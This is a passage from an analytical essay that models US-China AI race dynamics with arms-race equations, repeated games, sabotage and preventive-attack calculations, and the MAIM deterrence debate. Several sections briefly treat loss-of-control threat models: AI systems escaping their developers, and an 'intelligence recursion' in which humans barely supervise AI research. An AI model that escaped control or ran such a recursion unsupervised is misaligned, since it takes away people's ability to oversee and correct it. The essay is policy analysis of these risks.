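Grievance affects where a race settles but not whether it settles, so even two contented countries can end up in a runaway race. Suppose fatigue is 0.4 and both grievances are −1. Both countries disarm if each starts with fewer than 10 units of arms, but if each starts with more than 10, both arm without limit, even though neither has any aggressive aim. Richardson suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensiveness.

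The outcome also depends on what each country reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which a country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, so that the reaction term becomes *k*(*y* − *x*). This version always settles, and he rejected it as inadequate because real arms races do occur. If each country instead wants to be twice as strong as its rival, the term becomes *k*(2*y* − *x*). With *k* at 0.5 and fatigue at 0.4, the race then grows exactly as fast as the runaway case in the table. The race could therefore settle if both governments would accept parity, but not if both insist on a large lead.

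### Reaction and fatigue in an AI race

In an AI race, *x* and *y* could stand for the effort each country puts in, such as money, chips and researchers. Reaction is the extra effort a country makes after its rival makes an announcement or releases a new model. For example, Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap has been used to argue against an American pause.

Fatigue includes the cost of data centres, shortages of electricity and chips, and delays for safety work. These stabilise a race only if their burden grows with the programme. Electricity shortages meet this condition because each new data centre makes the next one harder to power. A safety rule would also meet it if it required more testing as effort increased. A rule that cut effort by a fixed amount would instead act like a lower *g*, reducing the level of the race but not its tendency to escalate without limit.

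Companies would build AI for profit even without a foreign rival, so "grievance" is a misleading name here. Profit can also weaken fatigue, the tendency of mounting expense to slow a buildup. Weapons seldom pay for themselves, but a company that sells AI services can spend the revenue on more chips.

Governments also take time to react to a rival, because approving a budget and building data centres takes months or years. In the basic equations, this delay changes the speed of the race but not the condition for stability. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) examines a more complex version, in which a stable balance can turn into repeating cycles once the delay passes a critical length.

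### How well the equations have fitted past races

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The combined total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had equal reaction and fatigue coefficients, which means the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total. The four increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million, which lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 a year. The race was unstable because this slope, his estimate of reaction minus fatigue, is positive.

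Four points are not much evidence, and Germany alone accounted for more than half of the last increase. The combined budget also doesn't show who was reacting to whom, since it could have followed the same line if each alliance had ignored the other and expanded its forces for domestic reasons. Smith notes that exponential growth might come from a military-industrial complex or from two countries responding to a third. Rapid growth in American and Chinese AI spending would not prove that either country was reacting to the other.

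According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of the kind Richardson proposed, and the estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure military spending. There is some evidence of a stable pattern between India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that studies of the two countries' military spending disagreed on whether an arms race existed. Richardson's equations are therefore more useful for working out how a race could escalate out of control than for predicting whether the US-China race will.

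They also leave out two features that matter a great deal for AI. One is that capability depends on more than spending. A country with a cheaper training method can move ahead without spending more, and a country with a large budget can make little progress if it funds the wrong approach.

The race to superintelligence also has a finish. Smith points out that athletes have a finish line, while countries in an arms race do not. A navy that falls behind this year can rebuild next year, but a country that falls behind just before its rival builds superintelligence may never get another chance. Richardson's equations describe, in his words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but governments that can see a finish coming will plan for it.

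### The RAND repeated game

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot model of the race to AGI into a series of rounds that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, both countries choose baseline or accelerated development. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return from the AI it already has, and they play another round. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives and the countries get their payoffs from the one-shot model. The letters *A*, *B*, *c* and *x* mean the same as in that model, so *x* is still the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates.

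Each country's interim return is *C* if both choose baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*.

In the simplest version, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *u* a country's payoff on arrival, *v* its interim return for each round before then, and *q* its expected total. Then *q* = (1 − *p*)*u* + *p*(*v* + *q*), which gives *q* = *u* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)]*v*. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the average number of interim returns a country collects, which is 9 when *p* is 0.9 and 1 when *p* is 0.5.

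A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* when AGI arrives, but gives up *C* − *F* in every round before that. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

*C* − *F* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

With the earlier illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, the last bracket is 0.6. Restraint then requires an interim reward, *C* − *F*, of about 0.07 a round when *p* is 0.9, but 0.6 when *p* is 0.5. When AGI is far off, a country collects the reward over many rounds, so a small one is enough.

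That reward may not exist, though. A country that accelerates alone will probably have better products to sell in the meantime, which would make *F* larger than *C*. Restraint then fails at every value of *p* in this example. It could hold only if careful development earned more in each round, perhaps because customers trusted it more or because speed was expensive.

### Grim trigger

Countries can also base their choices on what has happened so far. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both choose baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The threat to accelerate is credible in this model as long as accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

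A country that breaks the agreement is ahead for one round, after which its rival responds and the advantage disappears. The danger remains, because both now accelerate until AGI arrives. Restraint holds if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is the long-term loss from ending mutual restraint, and the right side is the gain from being ahead for one round. If the pace of development doesn't affect interim returns, the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In the example, this is *c* > 1.6 × (1 − *p*). A *c* of 1 is enough when *p* is above 0.375, so the threat of punishment can sustain restraint without any interim reward.

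This assumes the rival notices and responds by the next round. If the rival needs *n* rounds, the chance that AGI arrives before it responds is 1 − *pⁿ*, which replaces 1 − *p* in the condition. The table combines these results.

| *p* | Interim reward needed if countries commit to one pace (*c* = 1) | Value that *c* must exceed under grim trigger, with no interim reward | Slowest response that still sustains restraint (*c* = 1, no interim reward) |
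|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 9 rounds |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 round |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.12 | Restraint fails |

When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint holds even if a rival takes nine rounds to catch a cheater, but when the chance is 50% per round, the rival has to respond in the next round for restraint to hold.

The model probably overstates how effective punishment would be, because in the model a cheater loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival responds. In reality, a cheater would keep some of the progress it had made. If it kept half of its advantage, giving it a 60% chance of finishing first instead of 70%, restraint in the example would require *p* to be above 0.75.

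### Why restraint weakens near the finish

Each row of the table describes a separate race rather than a stage of the same one, because Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant within each race and leave a changing *p* to future work. If *p* falls during a race, restraint can fail long before the race ends.

Suppose *c* is 1, interim returns don't depend on pace, and both governments know that *p* will drop to 0.3 on a certain date and stay there. From that date, both will accelerate regardless of what happened before. In the round before it, neither can deter the other by threatening to accelerate, because both will do so anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both countries accelerate now, even if *p* is 0.9 today. Game theorists have long known that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels this way if everybody knows which round is the last.

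Uncertainty about the date can prevent the unravelling. If *p* is 0.9 and nobody knows when *p* will fall, grim trigger still works as long as the chance that the final phase begins in the next round is below about 58%. A small interim reward also helps. In the last round before the known date, a country gains only 0.06 by accelerating if *p* is still 0.9, so a reward of 0.07 would keep it at baseline. Neither remedy lasts through the final phase, when accelerating gains a country much more.

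Restraint weakens near the finish only if the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone lowers a country's payoff on arrival by 1.4, so the only reason to do it is to earn more before then. When each country commits to one pace, restraint at *p* = 0.9 lasts only if accelerating alone earns less than about 0.16 extra a round. At *p* = 0.5, closer to the finish, that limit rises to 1.4. If both governments fear the finish enough and each still trusts the other, restraint therefore becomes stronger as the finish approaches.

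### The breakout sprint

Abraham and colleagues note that punishment can work only if a country can detect that its rival has accelerated. Tan agrees that good monitoring would calm the early part of a race, but thinks it could also set off a sprint at the end.

Early on, the leader might learn from inspections that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. It can then wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself, rather than deploying just to get ahead. In the earlier example of Tan's model, this raises the value at which the leader deploys AGI from 1.25 to 6.25. Near the end, the laggard learns from inspections that the leader is almost ready. Tan argues that the laggard may then deploy an unsafe system prematurely to avoid losing everything, which he calls "breakout" instability.

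Tan makes this argument only in words, but we can use his payoffs to calculate when a breakout would make sense. Suppose AGI is worth 4, deploying it subtracts 1 from a country's payoff, ruin subtracts 20 from each country's payoff, and the leader's system has an 80% chance of being aligned. The laggard's expected payoff is −4 if it waits and 24π − 21 if it deploys first, where π is the probability that its own system is aligned. It therefore does better by deploying first if π is above 71%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

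| Case | Chance of alignment above which the laggard deploys first |
|---|---|
| Original example | 71% |
| AGI is worth 15 | 49% |
| Ruin costs each country 100 | 78% |
| Defeat by an aligned rival costs the laggard 10 | 38% |

A laggard would deploy a very unsafe system only if the prize were large or defeat terrible. The worse a catastrophe would be, the less likely the laggard is to break out. The same is true of any country that thinks its own system is less safe than its rival's.

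A laggard that is far behind is also unlikely to break out. In Tan's model, a laggard must spend about three quarters as much time on safety research as the leader to reach 71% when the leader has reached 80%. The sprint is therefore mainly a danger between close rivals, although a leader that expected one might deploy early to prevent it.

None of this is a good argument against monitoring. Without it, the leader would lose the calm early period, and a frightened laggard might sprint because of a false rumour. Neither country could rely on grim trigger either, because neither would know when to respond.

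### If AI speeds up AI research

These results could change considerably if AI systems did much of the work of building their successors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this feedback with a "recursive reproduction number", which is the boost that an improvement in AI gives to further research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1.

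In Richardson's equations, such feedback offsets fatigue. If each unit of a country's AI effort adds *s* to its own growth, fatigue falls from *a* to *a* − *s*. With fatigue starting at 0.8 in both countries, an *s* of 0.2 raises the level at which each side settles from 3.3 to 10. An *s* of 0.4 turns the stable race into the runaway one, although either country would still settle if it had no rival. If *s* were greater than 0.8, a country's effort would grow without limit even without a rival, so restraint by the other side could not prevent it.

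Burtsev finds a similar effect among research organisations. Each organisation may have a reproduction number below 1, but the network as a whole can exceed 1 if improvements spread between them. For example, if each improvement in one of two countries leads to 0.7 further improvements at home and 0.4 in the other country, the combined number is 1.1. Here ideas, software and staff cross the border, whereas in Richardson's model alarm does, and a US-China race could involve both.

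In Burtsev's account, growth could end if research becomes so much harder that the number falls below 1 again. The time needed to build and test each new system also limits how fast growth can be. If the number is 1.5 and a development cycle lasts six months, the effect of an extra improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however much money a country spends. But the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so two governments that watched only test scores might not notice that they had entered a different kind of race.

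In the RAND game, faster research lowers *p* and leaves less time to respond to a cheater. It could also make a small head start more decisive. If *x* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of speed doubles from 1.6 to 3.2. A shared danger of 3 then no longer makes restraint an equilibrium in the one-shot game, as it did before. With a *c* of 1, grim trigger requires *p* above 0.69 instead of 0.375, just when *p* is falling. But a faster race might also be more dangerous, and restraint would become easier again if *c* rose by more than the value of speed did.

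The incentive to race depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as well as development. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that start level with safety research do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if the risk of disaster from racing is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development, and α − β is how quickly both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 5% a year. If AI speeds up only development and *g* falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 9% a year.

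Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development. In their model, firms earn profits until a disaster happens and never reach a finish, so the threat of future racing can keep supporting restraint. In a race for a single decisive prize, that threat would weaken as the finish approached.

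Tan treats self-improvement as widening the range of possible outcomes. His deployment thresholds don't depend on that range, so self-improvement leaves them unchanged. It would, however, shorten the early calm, and the leader might become far more capable before a laggard a few months behind had anything to deploy. A breakout would then be impossible, and the laggard would have to accept defeat or find some way to stop the leader's programme.

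## Checking for sabotage and preventive attack

A laggard that cannot win the race and will not accept defeat could try to stop the leader's programme by sabotage or force. Such an attack is preventive if the laggard strikes because it expects to be weaker later, and preemptive if it strikes because it expects the leader to strike very soon. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller uses "preventive attack" broadly to cover cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes.

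### Why a declining state may attack

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff. Another was the commitment problem, where a settlement would suit both sides today but fails because one of them will have reason to break it later.

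A rising state can promise to treat its rival generously once it is stronger, but nobody will be able to make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a chance, even if the rising state has done nothing hostile and sincerely wants peace.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that a rising state can buy off its rival with concessions if power shifts slowly, but not if the rival is about to lose more than the rising state can give it in advance.

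Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. If the declining state fights now, it wins half of the total but loses 1 in the war, leaving it with 4. If it waits a year, a war would win it only a tenth of the remaining 9, which is less than the 1 it would lose by fighting. The rising state could then take everything, so the most it can offer now is this year's 1. That is less than 4, so the declining state fights. If the rising state also loses 1 in the war, each ends up with 4, although an even split without war would have given each 5.

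Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the share the declining state could win only from 50% to 48%. Fighting next year would still give it 0.48 × 9 − 1 = 3.32, so a concession of 0.68 this year is enough to keep the peace. The rising state also has a reason to keep making concessions, because its rival can still fight.

A sudden intelligence explosion is close to the worst case in Powell's argument. It could shift power permanently within months, and the leader could offer little in advance that was worth as much as the laggard's future independence. This is one reason Katzke and Futerman expect a race to raise the risk of great-power war.

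### What a strike is worth to the laggard

As an illustration, suppose the laggard's present position is worth 0.5 and would fall to 0.1 if its rival built superintelligence, which has a 60% chance of happening. If the laggard does nothing, the expected value of its position is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

Sabotage works half the time, and when it works the laggard keeps its 0.5. Its expected position after attempting sabotage is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.38. The laggard therefore gains from attempting sabotage if its losses from the attempt, including expected losses from any retaliation, are less than 0.12.

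If there is also a 15% chance that the rival's system escapes and the laggard loses a further 2, the laggard's average loss rises by 0.3. Sabotage removes half of that added loss, so the largest loss the laggard should accept to carry out sabotage rises from 0.12 to 0.27.

Here, a greater fear of losing control gives a country more reason to attack, whereas in several of the earlier models it gave more reason to pause. A government can prevent accidents in its own programme by stopping, but it can prevent an accident in its rival's programme only by persuading or forcing the rival to stop. A government that accepted Tegmark's warning could therefore ban superintelligence at home and sabotage it abroad without contradicting itself.

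The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Most the laggard should pay, ignoring escape | Most it should pay, counting escape |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Sabotage works a quarter of the time | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The laggard's position would fall only to 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| An escape would cost the laggard 10 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The second row also describes sabotage that works half the time but only delays the rival, provided half of the delayed programmes later succeed and bring the same dangers. The third row could describe a laggard whose nuclear weapons still protect it, so it has little reason to fear the rival's victory but could still be harmed by an accident in the rival's programme.

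The risk of an escape is a reason to attack only if attacking lowers the total chance of an escape. If the laggard stopped its rival and then built its own system with the same 15% risk, it would have replaced its rival's risk with an equal one. Sabotage could also make an accident more likely if the victim rebuilt in a hurry.

The laggard also has to weigh the risk of war. A 5% chance of a war in which the laggard loses 10 adds 0.5 to its expected loss from attacking. This deters the laggard in every case except the one where it would also lose 10 from an escape. On these numbers, an open attack on a nuclear-armed country is therefore hard to justify, but covert sabotage with little risk of war is much easier. Mueller points out that if an attack has almost no downside, a state has little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail.

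### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the race to AGI could lead to a preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion using a framework of variables that affect the pressure to attack. No one has fought a war over AGI, so the conclusion depends on how well these scenarios reflect what governments would do.

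A country with a monopoly expects to decline if its rival catches up, so it has a motive for sabotage too, although the commitment problem seems at first to give the laggard the strongest one. If there is a 60% chance that the monopolist's position will fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and sabotage works half the time, it should also be willing to give up as much as 0.12 to attempt it. AGI might make its sabotage more effective, and at a 90% success rate the figure would rise to about 0.22. The monopolist would also know what AGI could do, whereas a laggard deciding whether to strike before its rival has AGI must guess.

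Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would shift power far enough to justify an attack. In his chapter for Perry World House, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. In an earlier age it would have been almost helpless against a great power, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that a disarming first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test them. Even if AGI improved the odds, he thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely. He worries more that two governments in an intense crisis would each fear that the other was about to attack.

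Mueller accepts that AGI may do less than its enthusiasts expect, but he argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about it, so a government could start a war over an imaginary advantage. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race.

He also gives reasons why they might not attack. China might be content to follow closely behind, copy American research and put it to use more effectively. An attack would then disrupt the work China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Wars between states are also rare, and Mueller thinks leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks.

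If beliefs matter this much, warnings about powerful AI could be dangerous in themselves. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, described this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. Keeping governments ignorant seems indefensible, but governments that understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to fight over it. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits that Washington has limited influence over such claims, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

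### Turning the threat of sabotage into deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would use the temptation to sabotage rivals' AI projects to stabilize the race. If the threat of sabotage deters every bid for sole control of advanced AI, nobody has to carry it out.

The proposal assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, that they could not trust it to refrain, and that they would notice its bid before it succeeded and be able to stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They think this is also a likely route to losing control, because people would barely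 supervise the systems designing their successors. That risk would give even allies of the leading country a reason to want the project stopped.

MAIM offers an answer to the commitment problem. The leader cannot make a binding promise about how it will behave once it has superintelligence, but it can make a believable promise not to build superintelligence alone, as long as its rival keeps the ability to detect an attempt and sabotage it.

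Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM, which threatens to disable a project before it is finished, from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM therefore doesn't require forces that can survive a first strike, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

For MAIM to be stable, states would still have to make clear which projects they would not tolerate, and agree on graduated responses so that a first act of sabotage did not lead straight to war. They would also need ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack need not kill civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation.

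Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja supported this claim by noting that the largest data centres were hard to hide or bury, that security at most AI companies was lax and that the supply of advanced chips was fragile. This is good evidence that the projects are vulnerable. But deterrence also requires a government to hold back because it fears sabotage, and their essay names no project that a government has slowed for this reason. They describe the default situation as unstructured preemption and propose ways to make it more stable, so most of the deterrence is still a proposal.

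### Whether the threat is credible

A government that abandons its AI programme for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage happened. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) concluded that even a credible threat might not deter a determined rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argued that the basic threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Each would doubt that the other would start a nuclear war over a computing project.

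Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states don't have to demand a complete halt. They could threaten only the most dangerous work, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone. Suppose the leader values its ordinary programme at 0.5, a successful bid for superintelligence at 0.9, and a bid disabled by a rival at 0.2. It then does better to stick with its ordinary programme if the chance of losing the bid to sabotage is above 57%. If its rivals demanded that it give up AI altogether, and complying also left it with 0.2, it would have nothing to lose by making the bid.

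This answers the objection about incentives, but the sabotage still has to work often enough. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that a powerful state will attack a programme it fears. But China and the United States could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

Mueller thinks that small or ambiguous attacks could fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, but that crippling the large American AI industry by force would take more than a few limited strikes. MAIM therefore works only if some kind of sabotage is mild enough for a government to risk and effective enough to stop the project. Such sabotage may be possible while AI development depends on a few vulnerable sites, but it would become harder as the industry spread out.

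Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can help if deterrence fails. A determined rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it refused inspections and ignored milder interventions, others would learn that its intentions were hostile, but only at a late and dangerous stage of the race.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. Their reply is plausible when a state really is seeking dominance. But a company that wants better products may do much the same research as a government that wants to overpower its rivals, and a country considering sabotage would have to judge which purpose the research served.

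Mazarr also objects that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for action. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold and propose an intelligence recursion instead. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is only weak evidence that vague threats work, since rivals might have had other reasons for not attacking the American power grid.

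Even a recursion could be hard to recognise, because AI systems may take over research gradually. A government that waited until people had no role might wait too long, but one that acted when AI systems were doing most of the work might attack a programme still under close human control. Mueller points out that a precise limit makes the threat more believable but also lets a rival come right up to it without fear.

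### Whether rivals could see a bid in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that MAIM requires more knowledge of a rival's programme than either country is likely to have. He gives four reasons. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms are harder to see and may matter just as much. Progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work could be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying on a rival can also look much like stealing its research, so it may provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

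He gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 had cost much less and needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Counting chips would have been a poor way to predict what DeepSeek was about to do.

A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence and lose the race, or mistake ordinary work for a bid and start a conflict. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly concluding that China is about to pull ahead.

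False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because real bids would be rare. Suppose a rival makes a secret bid in 5% of years, and spies detect 90% of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of years without one. Over 1,000 years, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If a government attacked after every alarm, about two thirds of its attacks would hit a rival that had made no bid. If the laggard in the original example had to act on an alarm like this, the largest loss it should accept to attack would fall from 0.27 to about 0.09.

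Arnold worries more that each side would come to fear the other's mistakes. If Washington thinks that Beijing will attack as soon as it believes an American breakthrough is close, Washington may want to attack first, and Beijing may reason the same way. This could happen even if neither side wants a war or is close to superintelligence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks this danger is worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers had years to develop doctrines and lines of communication, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

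Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with the race itself, and that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. They are right that the danger comes from the race, but Arnold is asking whether MAIM would work. MAIM requires states to sabotage the right projects, and they need accurate intelligence to do that.

Their reply about speed is stronger. Other critics had argued that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years, which might give rivals enough time if they noticed the recursion when it started. If the recursion was faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

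### Whether deterrence has a stable equilibrium

*The Jackpot Jinx*, an online post about *Superintelligence Strategy*, objects that MAIM does not lead to a stable equilibrium. A simple game shows how MAIM could be unstable. The leader chooses between its ordinary programme and a bid for superintelligence, while the rival chooses whether to sabotage it. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff, then the rival's. For simplicity, sabotage always works in this game, and the payoffs are illustrative.

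| | Rival leaves the programme alone | Rival sabotages the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps to its ordinary programme | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Leader makes a bid for superintelligence | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4 |

Suppose neither side can see the other's choice before making its own. If the rival leaves the programme alone, the leader wants to make the bid. If the leader makes the bid, the rival wants to sabotage it. If the rival will sabotage the programme, the leader does better to avoid the bid. But if the leader avoids the bid, the rival would rather save itself the effort of sabotage. So for every combination of choices, one side wants to change its own.

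In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably. With these numbers, the leader makes the bid 25% of the time and the rival sabotages the leader 80% of the time. Three quarters of the sabotage therefore hits a leader that is keeping to its ordinary programme. The leader's average payoff is 0.34 and the rival's is 0.4, although both would get 0.5 if the leader held back and the rival did not sabotage it.

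The result changes if the rival can see what the leader is doing and respond in time. The leader then knows it will get 0.2 from a bid and 0.5 from its ordinary programme, so it holds back. The rival has no reason to attack, and both get 0.5. MAIM can therefore be stable in this game, but only if the rival can observe bids well enough. If the rival detects 80% of bids and its sabotage works 60% of the time, it stops only 48% of bids, which is below the 57% needed to deter the leader.

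Greater protection for AI programmes would have two opposing effects on the result. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A resilient industry is a less tempting target because, in the laggard's calculation, halving the chance that sabotage works also halves the largest loss the laggard should accept to attempt it.

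But a leader whose programme is hard to sabotage has less reason to hold back. If protection reduced the chance of losing a bid from 70% to 40%, the leader in the example would make the bid. Protection can therefore improve crisis stability, because neither side gains much by striking first, but worsen arms race stability. This is the main disagreement between supporters of resilience and supporters of MAIM. Mueller doubts that the United States could keep its AI industry vulnerable even if it wanted to, because the industry is large and belongs to several private companies.

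### What happens when sabotage is a normal move

MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to prevent dangerous projects. Root examines what happens when the United States and China can use sabotage as an ordinary part of their competition. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but both countries adopt a policy of sabotage. In such a game, a promise to sabotage only a dangerous project has no effect, because each country has to choose before it knows what the other has done.

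Root then makes the game more realistic in stages. He first adds "wonder weapons" (powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce), then repeated play, and then preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, the threat of future punishment could persuade both countries to hold back. But repetition could have the opposite effect if gains carry over from one round to the next. A country that lost ground in one round would start the next in a worse position, giving it another reason to sabotage its rival before falling too far behind.

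In Root's last version, accumulating risks make cooperation possible. These include misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI to others, which the two countries could work together to prevent. This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which the danger of an escape made an attack more attractive.

The two results are compatible because a shared danger raises the value of anything that might remove it. In the example with an escape risk, stopping the rival's programme for certain would be worth 0.54 to the laggard. Sabotage works half the time, so it is worth half as much. An agreement would be worth more than sabotage if the rival was more than 50% likely to keep it, even ignoring the drawbacks of an attack. The laggard would probably have to give up its own programme in return, so the agreement might need to be more reliable than that. Fear of an accident could push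 two governments towards either a treaty or sabotage, depending on whether they could verify a treaty.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Most of the writers discussed so far think speed makes the race more dangerous, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues the opposite in her chapter for Perry World House. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, during a long period when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or intend, and so tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

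Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings. Governments could use it to simulate crises, predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Rivals could agree on common methods for testing their simulations without sharing one system. If their forecasts became more alike, each could predict the other more easily.

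As an illustration, suppose each year of ambiguity carries a 2% chance of a war caused by miscalculation. The chance of war is then about 33% over twenty years and 10% over five. Shortening the period from twenty years to five reduces the total risk unless the faster race raises the yearly risk above about 7.8%. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which gives her argument more force than it would have if AGI were close.

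Her argument also assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power in use, to keep their expectations realistic. She admits that this transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Without transparency, moving faster would give governments less time to find out what their rivals were doing. Brundage adds that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he expects the consequences to become more serious as AI improves. She does not count the added risk of losing control when she compares a short ambiguous period with a long one.

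Fearon distinguishes private information from commitment problems as causes of war. Kreps offers a remedy for the first, since governments that understand each other are less likely to fight by mistake. But a commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything. If two governments agreed exactly on when the leader would finish and how powerful it would become, the laggard would know how long it had left to attack. Faster development could make the problem worse by shifting power in less time, leaving the leader fewer chances to offer concessions.

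Kreps's remedy works best if both countries reach AGI at about the same time and neither gains a decisive advantage. The ambiguity then ends without either side facing permanent defeat. If only one country reaches AGI, Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests that the more dangerous period could begin when AGI arrives, as the winner considers attacking to keep its monopoly.

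## Setting the inputs from current evidence

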